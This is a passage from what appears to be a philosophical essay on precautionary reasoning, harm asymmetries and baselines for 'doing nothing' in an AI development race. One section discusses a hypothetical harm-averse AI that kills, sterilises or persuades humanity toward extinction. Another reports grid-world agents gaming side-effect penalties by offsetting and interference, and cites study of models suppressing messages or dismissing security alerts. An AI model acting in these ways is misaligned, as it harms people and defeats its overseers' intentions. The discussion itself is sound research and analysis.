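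The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the precautionary principle, taken literally, "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A government that applied the strong version to AI might have to forbid a dangerous training run, forbid a ban on training because it could delay life-saving medicine, and forbid leaving the companies alone because they would carry on with the training run.

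The strict robustness test avoids this deadlock only because it exempts inaction. Similarly, Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. He still accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, but he wants regulators to consider the dangers on every side. An actor who used the strong principle to defend inaction would therefore have to explain why the risks of inaction should be left out.

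The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to save the principle by limiting when it applies. His Core Precautionary Principle, from 2006, tells decision-makers to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under certain conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- They have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
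- The alternatives have possible outcomes that they couldn't accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic and not merely imaginable.

The last condition rules out many far-fetched scenarios that would otherwise count against every option. The other conditions would make the rule hard to use in an AI race. People disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe, which may satisfy the first condition, and extinction would satisfy the third. But someone who expects superintelligence to add centuries to her life cares a great deal about gains beyond the minimum. A single funder also has no cautious option that guarantees an acceptable minimum, because the companies may cause a catastrophe whether or not she makes a grant. If enough governments could jointly halt dangerous training, they might have such an option. Gardiner's rule would then support a halt, provided that they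 could accept losing the benefits and that the halt had no comparably bad outcome.

Other philosophers doubt that the principle has a core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation fit our intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does, and that it makes little sense to rank versions of precaution from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) questions the focus on unknown probabilities. It argues that the better reason to emphasise bad scenarios is a willingness to give them more attention even when the probabilities are known, without having to ignore everything else.

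Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other plausible standards for decisions. Some defenders replied that his results don't cover cases where probabilities are unknown or values can't be compared, which are the cases the principle is meant for. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the results to both kinds of case. So an actor whose moral views share no common scale can't assume that the missing scale protects a precautionary rule from inconsistency.

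Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, gives the most direct reply to Sunstein. He treats the precautionary principle as a template with three parts: how serious the harm has to be, how much evidence there has to be for it, and what precaution to take. The parts have to fit together, which he calls proportionality, and this involves two requirements. Consistency requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing the precaution with the lower costs when several pass. Steel also thinks that uncertainty shouldn't be a reason to do nothing about a serious threat, so a version that forbids every option fails as a version of the principle.

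Suppose a government adopts a rule to prevent any activity that has a scientifically plausible way of causing human extinction. Training very powerful AI systems might well meet that standard. A slowdown in one country might meet it too, if it let a less careful country take the lead. The rule would then count against the slowdown it was supposed to justify. The government could require stronger evidence of harm, but it would then have to check whether the danger from training still qualified. Or it could look for a different precaution, such as a slowdown that several countries verify together, or independent tests before each large training run.

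Steel's approach doesn't automatically determine which option to choose, and someone could adjust the evidence requirement until the rule favoured what she already wanted. But she has to apply the same standard to the threat and to the remedy. This removes inaction's exemption from the strict test, because a threat that meets the standard gives her a reason to address it.

### Those who intervene and those who run the race

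The asymmetry could restrain people who want to change the course of AI development, or the companies and governments already competing to build AI.

The best case for restraining interveners relies on how little they know about their own effects. Suppose good and bad results would be equally large, and count bad ones three times. Even at odds of 51 to 49, slightly better than Karnofsky gives his own work, the expected value is

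0.51 − (3 × 0.49) = −0.96,

and it would turn positive only if the chance of doing good were above 75%. Few people working on AI risk could honestly claim to be that sure. They have also not obtained the consent of the people their work might hurt, and they can't avoid responsibility for a project that backfires by saying that they meant well.

This case is weaker than the sum makes it look. Many unsuccessful projects have no effect, and some bad results would occur because the project failed to help, not because it harmed anyone. If most of the good consists of preventing harm, Shiffrin's version gives it the same weight as the bad, and the expected value is slightly positive again (3 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.49 = +0.06). The case is strongest against an intervener who takes direct risks with other people's lives, for example by speeding up one company's research in the hope that it will be more careful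 than its rivals.

The best argument for restraining those racing to build AI is that they create the danger. If a company trains a system that could kill people everywhere, it exposes them to a grave risk they haven't accepted, and it keeps much of the profit if things go well. The Wingspread statement would make the company prove that its system is safe, rather than making its critics prove that it is dangerous. A company that aims to cure diseases can fairly claim to be preventing harm, but that doesn't permit it to risk everyone else's life, just as saving more passengers doesn't permit the community to use Kamm's ambulance.

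The excuse that a rival would have taken the same risk is no better here than it was for the arms trader. Unruh argues in a doctoral thesis that an action can harm someone either by making a difference to their harmed condition or by causally contributing to it. On that account, a company whose product contributes to a disaster can count as harming the victims even if the disaster would have happened anyway.

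On balance, the asymmetry restrains companies that take grave risks more than it restrains most people who try to reduce those risks. A funder who pays for research into detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems exposes far fewer people to danger than a company that trains such a system. But the asymmetry doesn't give her a strong reason to stop the company, because it requires each actor only to avoid doing harm herself. On Kagan's version, she counts the harm she prevents only as a benefit.

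Critics find this hard to accept. Suppose a company's training run will harm people by 5, and an intervention would stop it but harm others by 2. Intervening would reduce the total harm from 5 to 2, yet Kagan's version again gives 5 − (3 × 2) = −1, so the actor must not intervene. The company should have counted the 5 three times and gone ahead only for a benefit above 15. If it ignores the principle, nobody gives those 5 units extra weight, and the principle restrains only the people who follow it.

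A committed defender can accept this, since the driver in Rescue also allows more deaths than she prevents by stopping. But it matters whom the intervention harms. Most people who believe in constraints on harming would allow others to stop an AI company from taking grave risks with other people's lives, even if this harmed the company somewhat, because the company is endangering people and the person on the path isn't. Patients who would have to wait longer for a treatment are more like the person on the path, although depriving them of a treatment that doesn't exist yet is usually easier to justify than running someone over. A slowdown is therefore easier to defend if its burdens fall mainly on the companies creating the danger, and governments could design one that way, for instance by exempting AI systems built for a single medical purpose.

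## Whether the asymmetries survive long-run effects

The cases so far mostly involve harms that someone could foresee, such as a death on a narrow path or a longer wait for a treatment. But an intervention in AI development, like anything else people do, also has effects that nobody can foresee, and these may be far larger. If the doing/allowing distinction and the harm-benefit asymmetry apply to those effects too, they seem to rule out much more than interventions in AI.

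MacAskill and Mogensen devised several of the cases in the last two sections to make this point. The conclusion of their Paralysis Argument (*Philosophers' Imprint*, 2021) is that anyone who accepts both principles should do as little as possible. They think this is absurd, and that people who hold the principles must therefore give them up or change something else in their moral outlook.

### From a shopping trip to the far future

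Suppose you drive to the supermarket. You slightly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child later that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception once it has altered the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives. One trip may affect fewer days than that, but it still carries a significant risk of changing a conception, which is enough for their argument.

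Everything the new child does depends partly on your trip, and so does everything her descendants do. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. So once your trip has changed the identities of a hundred motorists, we would expect them to be involved in about one fatal accident. The motorists who would have existed instead would have had accidents too. Your trip therefore causes some deaths and prevents others, and both numbers keep growing for as long as there are people.

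You have no reason to expect more deaths than lives saved, or the reverse. Someone who gives harms and benefits equal weight could treat them as cancelling out, but someone who accepts the asymmetries can't. For her, the trip is like rolling the enchanted dice that MacAskill and Mogensen call the Dice of Fortuna, except that she gets milk instead of a dollar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that your trip will eventually cause 1,000 deaths and save 1,000 lives. If you stay at home, 1,000 other people will die and 1,000 others will live. A death you cause counts as much as six deaths you allow, since the weight has to be above five to stop the driver in Rescue. The trip then scores

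1,000 − (6 × 1,000) = −5,000,

and staying at home scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The milk doesn't make up the difference. Neither would saving a child's life on the way, which adds one life directly and also adds the unforeseeable effects of everything the child and her descendants go on to do.

The calculation assumes that saving a life yourself counts for no more than letting someone else save it. If benefits you brought about also counted six times, the trip would score 0 as well, and the argument would fail. MacAskill and Mogensen use Medicine to rule out this weighting. Under it, giving the vial to one person yourself would score 6 and letting someone else save five people with it would score 5, so you would have to save the one.

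The argument therefore seems to imply that you should stay at home and keep as still as you can. You couldn't even seal yourself in a bomb shelter in Utah, because you would have to travel there and buy provisions. The closest real practice MacAskill and Mogensen find is *sallekhana*, the ideal death in Jain ethics, in which a person sits motionless until they starve.

This is far more than a defender of inaction on AI wanted to prove. If unforeseeable harms are a reason not to fund alignment research, they are also a reason not to do everyday things like buying milk. And a foundation that stays out of the AI race but still hires staff, rents offices and funds hospitals isn't inactive in the sense the argument requires.

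### Attempts to leave the long-run effects out

The obvious reply is that effects nobody can foresee don't matter morally. The philosopher James Lenman holds that people should ordinarily not concern themselves with such effects. MacAskill and Mogensen object to this view on two readings of "foresee". If it means being able to know that the harm will happen, the view permits reckless behaviour, since reckless people seldom know that someone will die. If it means that the harm is probable enough, the view needs a threshold, and their case of the button that might kill a million people showed that no single threshold works.

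Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, points out an ambiguity in the idea of foreseeing harm. You can't foresee who will die because of a trip you take, or when, but you can foresee that some people will. Unruh imagines someone who could spill an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue. That person has a reason not to spill it, even without knowing who will drink the water.

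People may use gas ovens despite the slight risk of an explosion, and Unruh argues that banning all such risks would leave them with little authority over their own bodies and belongings. But this freedom extends only to small risks, so it does not seem to cover the trip to the supermarket, which is almost certain to cause deaths eventually.

Another reply is that the causal chain is too long and complex for you to count as doing the harm. On a theory like Woollard's, you do harm only if every link between your action and the harm is of the right kind. If each link had a 99.9% chance of qualifying, a chain of 10,000 independent links would almost certainly contain one that didn't. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case called Mystery Box, in which an illusionist invites you to press a button on an enormous box of machinery. Nobody knows how its millions of mechanisms work, but he tells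 you that when they finish, the person in the middle of the front row will be dead. If you press the button and she dies, you have killed her.

Mystery Box shows that complexity alone is no excuse. But it differs from the shopping trip because in Mystery Box you know in advance who will die. The well is a closer comparison, though the chemical in that case can only do harm, whereas the trip is as likely to save any given person as to kill her.

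That difference suggests a reply based on what people can expect. If nobody can expect to be worse off because of your trip, and you get some milk, then perhaps you can justify the trip to everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply because of Kamm's ambulance case. They think the community is not permitted to use the ambulance, even though it would improve everyone's chances of survival.

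MacAskill and Mogensen also consider a limit on how many people the trip could harm. On a common account of harm, an action harms someone only if she would have been better off without it, so your trip can't harm people who would never have existed without it. They reply that many deontologists reject this account. They add that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone the trip affected owed their existence to it, and until then it could harm many people who would have existed anyway.

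Finally, keeping still may do more than allow what follows. Earthquake is one example, and Bennett's theory suggests a more general problem. A particular future will happen only if you keep still, so on his theory you make it happen. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that this may not be true of any single event in that future. Suppose keeping still leads to three events, while each alternative leads to only two of them, with every pair equally common. Each event would then have happened under two thirds of the alternatives, although all three happen together only if you keep still.

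They also use Quinn's variation on the case of Henry, whose stillness lets dust set off an explosion that kills Bill. In this version, Henry is holding a net that will catch five falling people if he doesn't move. Quinn thinks Henry is permitted to keep still, and they agree, so keeping still seems morally closer to letting Bill die than to killing him. But they say they aren't completely confident that their argument requires stillness. It might require something almost as bleak, such as never planning or intending anything.

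Unruh doubts that a deontologist would gain much by showing that keeping still also does harm. Every option would then do harm, and you would presumably have to choose whichever did the least. In practice, that would be about as demanding as the consequentialism most deontologists want to avoid.

### The duty to improve the long-run future

MacAskill and Mogensen try to avoid the conclusion that we should do nothing by deliberately aiming to improve the long-run future. Shopping brings only a small, immediate benefit to weigh against enormous unforeseeable harms, while working to prevent an engineered pandemic or limit climate change also has possible long-run benefits. Southan explains in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the argument, that this response requires two further claims. Large enough benefits must be able to justify the harms, and tireless work for the long-run future must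 be the only reliable way to produce such benefits.

In the example above, suppose such a project also saves 10,000 lives in expectation. It scores 11,000 − (6 × 1,000) = +5,000, so you may go ahead. But this doesn't permit you to do anything else. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that every motion would have to serve posterity, which they call extraordinarily demanding. They don't regard this as decisive, because they think consequentialism has the same implication. Deontologists who accepted this solution could keep their constraints, but could no longer object that consequentialism is too demanding.

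For AI strategy, this points away from inaction. The only kinds of life that remain permissible are doing almost nothing at all and working constantly to improve the long-run future, which could well include work to prevent an AI catastrophe. Living an ordinary life while leaving the AI race to others is therefore impermissible.

An online essay objects that the way out fails by the argument's own standards. Anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes astronomical suffering more likely, and the asymmetry gives that suffering extra weight. If good and bad futures would be equally large and harms count six times as much as benefits, prolonging the future is permissible only if the chance that it will be good is above 6/7, or about 86%. If the bad future could be 100 times as bad as the good one is good, the chance would have to be above 99.8%. This objection is serious for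 work that only prevents extinction, but weaker for work to reduce s-risks, because that work can make extreme suffering less likely without prolonging the future.

The essay also argues that deontologists can reject the argument itself, so they don't need a way to avoid its conclusion. Having a child changes who will exist just as a traffic delay does, yet few deontologists think it is wrong to have children. Suppose you cut off a driver in traffic, not knowing that he is on his way to rob a bank. He arrives a few minutes late and robs it anyway. In a sense you caused that particular robbery, but you didn't harm its victims.

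The robbery case is persuasive, but the bank would have been robbed whatever you did. The shopping trip also changes who the victims are, and a deontologist has to explain why that doesn't matter.

### Whether anyone's risk goes up

Unruh explains this with an example in which Dave will die prematurely in 200 years if Cora drives to the supermarket today, and Eugen will if she stays at home. If she drives, one can say in hindsight that she harmed Dave. But when she chooses, there is no evidence that driving is more dangerous than staying at home for Dave or for anyone else.

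In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) defends the principle behind this solution. If, judged in advance, an action doesn't increase anyone's risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The trip's 1,000 deaths then count once each instead of six times. Its long-run effects come to 0, the same as for staying at home, so the benefit of getting the milk makes the trip the better choice.

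The constraint still applies in full when an action does put people at greater risk. Someone who balances a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge endangers the drivers below, and someone who spills the chemical endangers whoever will use the well, even if neither knows who the victims would be.

Kamm's ambulance looks like a problem for this principle, since it too lowers everyone's risk of dying. A possible answer comes from an earlier chapter of Unruh's thesis, where Unruh assumes that the constraint covers risks of being worse off in some respect, not only overall. The ambulance lowers a pedestrian's overall risk of dying but raises her risk of being run over by an ambulance, so on that assumption the constraint could still apply. Driving to the supermarket also slightly raises the risk of hitting a pedestrian, but everyday freedom does cover small risks of that kind.

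Judging risks in advance has other difficulties. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* discusses them for contractualists, who judge principles by the objections individuals could raise. Judging by people's prospects can make irrelevant facts about their identities morally important and can justify objectionable rules. Judging by outcomes has counterintuitive results when a society imposes risks on its members. A practical worry about judging by prospects is that learning who the victims will be could make a permissible act wrong, so an agent might prefer not to find out.

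Even so, Unruh's reply is the best available. It explains why the well and supermarket cases differ without relying on a probability threshold or a limit on the length of a causal chain.

### Limiting the constraint to intended harms

In *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, Chappell (2021) considers a different revision, which David O'Brien suggested in a reading group. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm that someone intends, as an end or a means, from harm they only foresee as a side effect. If the special constraints cover only intended harms, people can go shopping, because the distant deaths that result are neither their goal nor their means of getting the milk. Harmful side effects could still make an act wrong if they outweighed its benefits.

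But the driver in Rescue doesn't intend to kill the person on the path either, since her death does nothing to help him reach the beach. Most deontologists want to forbid driving on, so they need a further asymmetry, and the Paralysis Argument can start again from that. Chappell also mentions a similar 2014 paper by Howard Nye, "Chaos and Constraints", which argues against relying on double effect here by comparing small harms used as a means with larger harms that are side effects.

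The doctrine of double effect would be a poor choice for AI strategy in any case. It would remove the special objection to a slowdown that delays treatments or to research that backfires, but it would also remove the special objection to a company whose system might kill everyone, since the company doesn't intend those deaths either. The objection to the company would then have to rest on comparing harms and benefits.

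Chappell suspects that intuitions about constraints mostly depend on how salient the victim is. A person on the path is more salient than unknown people centuries from now. If salience is a bad reason to count some harms more than others, the constraint in Rescue may be no better founded than a constraint on shopping.

Salience may explain part of the intuition, but probably not all of it. Someone who poisons a well that people not yet born will drink from also seems to act wrongly, even though her victims are hardly vivid. Unruh's principle accounts for this case, but salience does not.

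### An AI that tries to avoid doing harm

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro argues that trying to make a powerful AI system safe by giving it moral principles that strongly discourage harm could make it more dangerous.

The system might do very little, or switch itself off, though users would probably replace an AI that refused many of their requests. D'Alessandro also thinks the same principles could lead the system to restrict what people do, or even to favour human extinction. Creating a person causes both suffering and happiness. If causing harm is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and the happiness in a typical life is not dramatically greater than the suffering, then creating people is wrong.

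Suppose an AI accepts this reasoning and expects people to settle the galaxy with its help, which could add something like 10^23 or 10^38 lives. If its goal is to minimise the number of wrongs it will ever commit, it could see killing or disabling the roughly 10^10 people now alive as the lesser wrong. If it must not commit any wrong along the way, it might consider painless sterilisation permissible, or try to persuade people to stop having children. D'Alessandro thinks that extinction after a persuasion campaign by a highly skilled AI would be a catastrophe even if people agreed to it.

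The simplest safeguards also have problems. A ban on any action that might cause serious harm would leave the AI unable to act, because almost every action might. Counting harms only twice as much as benefits would make procreation easier to justify, but the smaller the extra weight on harms, the more the theory resembles consequentialism. D'Alessandro thinks Unruh answers the Paralysis Argument correctly, but some of the danger remains, because the case against creating people can rest on the foreseeable suffering in an ordinary life.

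Most people who found that their moral theory supported extinction would take this as evidence against the theory, but one can't count on an AI to do the same. D'Alessandro's argument also undermines the idea that harm-averse principles favour leaving things alone, since the surest way for a powerful enough agent to limit harm may be to stop everyone else from acting. D'Alessandro isn't describing how any existing AI behaves or accusing deontologists of wanting extinction.

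### Keeping the asymmetry for foreseeable harms

A defender of inaction on AI might want to apply the asymmetry to foreseeable harms but not to unforeseeable ones. Unruh's principle allows roughly this. The defender can then accept that ordinary acts like going shopping are permissible, and still object to an intervention that endangers people. But unless she has some reason to think an intervention raises people's risk, she can't give extra weight to the possibility that it will backfire in ways nobody has thought of, as inaction also could.

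The asymmetry keeps its full force against a company whose training run might kill people, because the run foreseeably puts nearly everyone alive at greater risk. It also keeps whatever force it had against a slowdown that makes patients wait longer for a cure.

Alignment research is harder to classify. In the running example, it scores −2 on the suffering-focused view because an AI with almost the right goals might create suffering minds. This is a specific worry rather than mere ignorance, so the asymmetry may still apply. But many of those minds would never exist without such an AI, and it is debatable whether an action can raise the risk to someone who would otherwise never exist. If it can't, the −2 still counts, but only as much as equal suffering that the defender would allow by withholding the grant.

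There is a further difficulty with interventions in AI. Nothing suggests that a trip to the supermarket is more likely to harm a given person than to help her. A slowdown, by contrast, gives people definite reasons to expect both. It might lower everyone's risk by giving safety researchers more time, or raise it by letting a less careful country take the lead. An actor may be unable to say whether it raises anyone's risk overall, in which case Unruh's principle doesn't tell her whether the asymmetry applies. (She could bracket what she can't assess, but that would set aside the dangers of inaction along with those of the slowdown.)

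If she applies the asymmetry whenever she can't rule out an increase in risk, she is close to paralysis again, since she can rarely rule one out. If she applies it only when she has better reason to expect an increase than a decrease, she first has to compare the risks of intervening with the risks of doing nothing, which the strict robustness test did not require.

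## What counts as doing nothing in an AI race

To compare the risks of intervening with the risks of doing nothing, an actor has to know what doing nothing would be. People often say that it means keeping the status quo, but in an AI race that phrase can refer to at least three baselines:

- The present state of the world, in which nobody has built a superintelligence.
- The present course, on which companies and governments keep racing to build one.
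- The actor's own non-involvement, whatever everyone else does.

For a foundation that has never had anything to do with AI, staying out of the race also means leaving its present course unchanged, since the race goes on without it. Anyone already in the race has to choose between the two. A company that stops training models ends its involvement but changes the course of the race. Nobody can preserve both the present state and the present course, because the point of the race is to end the present state.

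The table compares four options with each baseline.

| Option | Present state | Present course | Own non-involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | Preserves it while the slowdown holds | Disrupts it | Departs from it, since governments must negotiate and enforce |
| One developer's halt | Preserves it only if rivals also fall short | Disrupts it a little | Fits it, at least from now on |
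| Grant for alignment research | Does not preserve it | Changes it a little, or so the funder hopes | Departs from it |
| Government's refusal to regulate | Lets it end if the race succeeds | Preserves it | Fits it only if the government isn't helping the companies |

None of the four options counts as doing nothing on all three baselines. The grant departs from all three, although most people would call it the mildest. A slowdown would change far more and take a great deal of activity to bring about. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks it could be even harder to arrange than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Yet supporters of a slowdown can truthfully say they want to keep the world as it is in one important respect.

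A slowdown would preserve the absence of superintelligence but let a lot else change. *Keep The Future Human* argues for preventing superintelligence, but also for continuing to build many other forms of AI as tools. A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post against pausing, predicted that if AI stopped getting more intelligent at 2027 levels, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as people adapted existing systems to things like robotics.

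### Each side's status quo

A slowdown keeps the present state but disrupts the present course, so its supporters and opponents can each accuse the other of status quo bias. This is the tendency to favour the present state or the default more than its merits justify.

Supporters of pausing or stopping AI development usually describe the race as what happens if people do nothing. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She asked how many more engineers must warn about "the catastrophic consequences of inaction", meaning the failure to regulate. The same article quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who thinks a good future probably requires the whole industry to depart from the "default path". *What if we just didn't build AGI?* criticises the way people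 in some circles take the arrival of artificial general intelligence as an axiom, discussing when it will come and whether anyone can align it, but seldom whether to leave it unbuilt.

Opponents describe the slowdown as the conservative choice. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI may come to drive most other technological progress. It also argues that major technologies have always destroyed what people thought of as the world. Farming would have looked like an existential risk to hunter-gatherers, and for many of their cultures it was one. On this view, people who want to stop AI mistakenly assume that everything valuable would end with the world they grew up in.

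Each side is right about what the other wants to keep, but neither accusation shows a bias, because people can have good reasons to want to keep the present state or the present course.

Bostrom illustrates the dispute about baselines by saying that developing superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you. Someone who declines to play roulette goes on living as before, but someone who refuses the surgery dies of the disease. Bostrom is right that everyone now alive will die under present conditions. The comparison suits his focus on existing people, but it works less well on other views, because humanity as a whole doesn't have a fatal disease just because each of its members is mortal. Surgery also requires the patient's consent, which in this case would mean the consent of eight billion people.

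Keeping things as they are could also preserve the current ranking of countries and companies. After several heads of US AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. This may be because a country trying to catch up would see a slowdown as a way to lock in someone else's lead.

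### Barnett on caution and overshooting

Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, denies that slowing down is a neutral choice. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) writes that caution across a whole society is "not a costless or neutral stance", because it typically requires top-down regulation, which involves coercion and reduces the freedom to experiment. He favours starting from a presumption of liberty because, he argues, the freedom to innovate has lifted billions of people out of poverty and lengthened their lives.

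Barnett is right that caution isn't neutral, but his presumption of liberty isn't neutral either. It in effect makes the present course the baseline, and that course puts people who never chose it at risk. Gaus at least defended "no law" as a default with a moral claim about coercion. Barnett relies more on the historical record, which may well be a good reason to leave AI companies alone. But if the reason is that freedom has better results, he can compare the results without a presumption.

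In practice he does compare them. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut the risk by one point, because nearly a billion people might die in the meantime whom AI-driven medicine could have saved.

A rough count of deaths leads to the same two conclusions. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths and ten points to 800 million. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay means at most about 62 million deaths and ten years about 620 million, somewhat fewer than Barnett suggests. By this count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Barnett thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely and that delay wouldn't meaningfully lower the risk. Someone who disagrees with him on those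 points could accept both of his trade-offs and still support a slowdown.

His worry about regulation does depend on an unusual baseline, the law that governments would eventually pass anyway, which may be very different from the law they have now. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he argued that society will respond strongly to AI even if effective altruists never campaign for it. He thinks societies overregulate most technologies, and he found it hard to name one that they clearly regulate too little. If so, campaigning for stricter rules would push governments further past the best level.

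Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ideal strictness of the law is 50 on a scale of 100, that the law now stands at 10, and that a campaign would add 10 to whatever level governments would otherwise reach. If they would reach 30 without the campaign, it takes them to 40 and helps, but if they would reach 60, it takes them to 70 and does harm. Whether the campaign helps therefore depends on what other people will do. An actor has to forecast that, and can't judge the campaign just by whether it would improve on today's law.

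Ryan Greenblatt replied that some fields were obviously underregulated, such as synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He thought governments also regulated AI far too little, even leaving aside the difficulty of alignment. He estimated about a 3% chance that someone would create an AI that year that could speed up AI research tenfold. Because a foreign power might steal such a system, he thought even a 3% chance justified rules requiring very high security.

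Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that institutions have often failed to deal with exponential trends until it was too late. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. So even if Barnett is right that governments will end up regulating AI heavily, the rules could still arrive too late to prevent a disaster.

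Bostrom has had a similar worry. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on an interview he gave, he thought it unlikely but possible that people would become so concerned about AI that they never built artificial general intelligence, which he would regard as a tragedy.

### Baselines in research on AI side effects

AI researchers met a small, precise version of this problem when they tried to train agents not to cause needless damage. An agent that has to carry a box across a room, for instance, should not break the vases on the way. Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used a general penalty. At each step the agent receives

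reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline state and β sets how much that matters. One of their measures, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world, compared with the baseline. They then tried three baselines in simple grid worlds.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, but once the person eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. With two of the three measures of deviation, the agent took the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

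The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. Under this baseline, the agent has no reason to touch the sushi, since the person would have eaten it anyway. But in another grid world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

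The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase and then has no incentive to put it back. This baseline did best overall in the experiments, but Krakovna and colleagues noticed a flaw. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent is therefore not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it too.

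Two years later, in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), described a more basic problem. An agent driving a car has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once the car is moving, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless the agent brakes. The agent receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is part of the baseline, so carrying on adds no further penalty and braking might even add one. The older inaction baseline, on which the car never set off, gives the agent a reason to brake. Krakovna suggested going back to a version of it and discouraging harmful offsetting through the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact.

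Some of these grid-world failures have close counterparts in an AI race. A developer that compares its next training run with carrying on as planned is like the car approaching the red light, because its baseline includes the danger it has already set in motion. If it compared the run with never having entered the race, it would have a reason to stop and perhaps to make up for earlier harm. An actor who assumes that a catastrophe is coming anyway is more like the driver on the winding road, since almost nothing she does will look bad compared with a crash.

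The starting-state baseline gives the wrong result for the hungry person's meal, but it works well for the vase, which ought to stay as it was. Supporters of a slowdown think that letting the race continue would destroy something valuable, as with the vase, while opponents think that stopping it would keep people from a benefit, as with the meal. Choosing a baseline can't settle which of them is right.

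The researchers could tell good baselines from bad ones only because they already knew what the agent should do with the sushi and the vase. In the comments on the 2020 post, one reader asked whether a baseline should itself be open to judgement, since by default a pedestrian sometimes dies. Krakovna answered that the baseline is "not intended to indicate what should happen, but rather what happens by ...". It is there to avoid penalising the agent for things it didn't cause. An actor who uses inaction as the baseline for a moral robustness test is relying on it for more than that.

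Some newer work on AI agents judges behaviour without an inaction baseline. *Propensity Inference* (2026) studies how a language model's surroundings affect how often it misbehaves, in scenarios such as handling a company's email. For each test environment, it defines misbehaviour as acting autonomously in ways that violate norms or human intentions, such as suppressing messages or dismissing security incidents. An assistant that dismisses a security alert has therefore misbehaved even if the company ends up exactly where it would have been with no assistant. This definition can cover omissions because it is based on what the model was supposed to do. The paper measures misconduct rather than training low-impact agents, so it doesn't replace the earlier research.

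### Consent, entitlement and reversibility

A baseline carries moral weight only if there is some reason why departures from it need justifying and the baseline itself does not. One possible reason is that people have consented to it. This counts heavily against treating the present course as the baseline, since most people exposed to the race never agreed to take part in it.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* ends by saying that our ancestors gave up the world they knew for progress and prosperity, and that its author is happy to make the same trade. But the post also describes how war, slavery and population replacement wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures. Nobody asked the people in those cultures whether they accepted the trade, and the people who are glad of it now are mostly descendants of those who gained from it.

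Of the four options, a developer's halt does best by the standard of consent. A company may have obligations to its investors and customers, but it needs nobody else's permission to stop. A grant requires an agreement between the funder and the researchers, though people whom the results might harm have no say in it. A slowdown overrides the objections of some companies and of patients who would rather accept the risks of faster progress. Elected governments can claim some authority to impose a slowdown on their own citizens, but they can claim the same authority for refusing to regulate, and people abroad have consented to neither. Even a halt leaves everyone exposed to risks from the remaining developers, which they haven't consented to either.

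People can also be entitled to something without anyone's agreement. Suppose everyone is entitled not to have their life put at grave risk by others. A developer whose training creates such a risk has a duty to stop, and a slowdown enforces that duty on all developers together. A government that refuses to regulate fails to protect its citizens. The foundation may choose whether to make the grant, because nobody is entitled to its money.

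Suppose instead that companies are entitled to use their own chips and staff as they please until someone proves they are doing harm. Then the slowdown takes something away from them, the refusal to regulate respects their rights, and the halt and the grant are optional. So the verdicts on the slowdown and the refusal to regulate depend on which rights people have. Rights-based views disagree about this, and on a total view rights have no weight of their own. An actor who chose one set of entitlements as her baseline would be imposing one moral view's assumptions on all the others.

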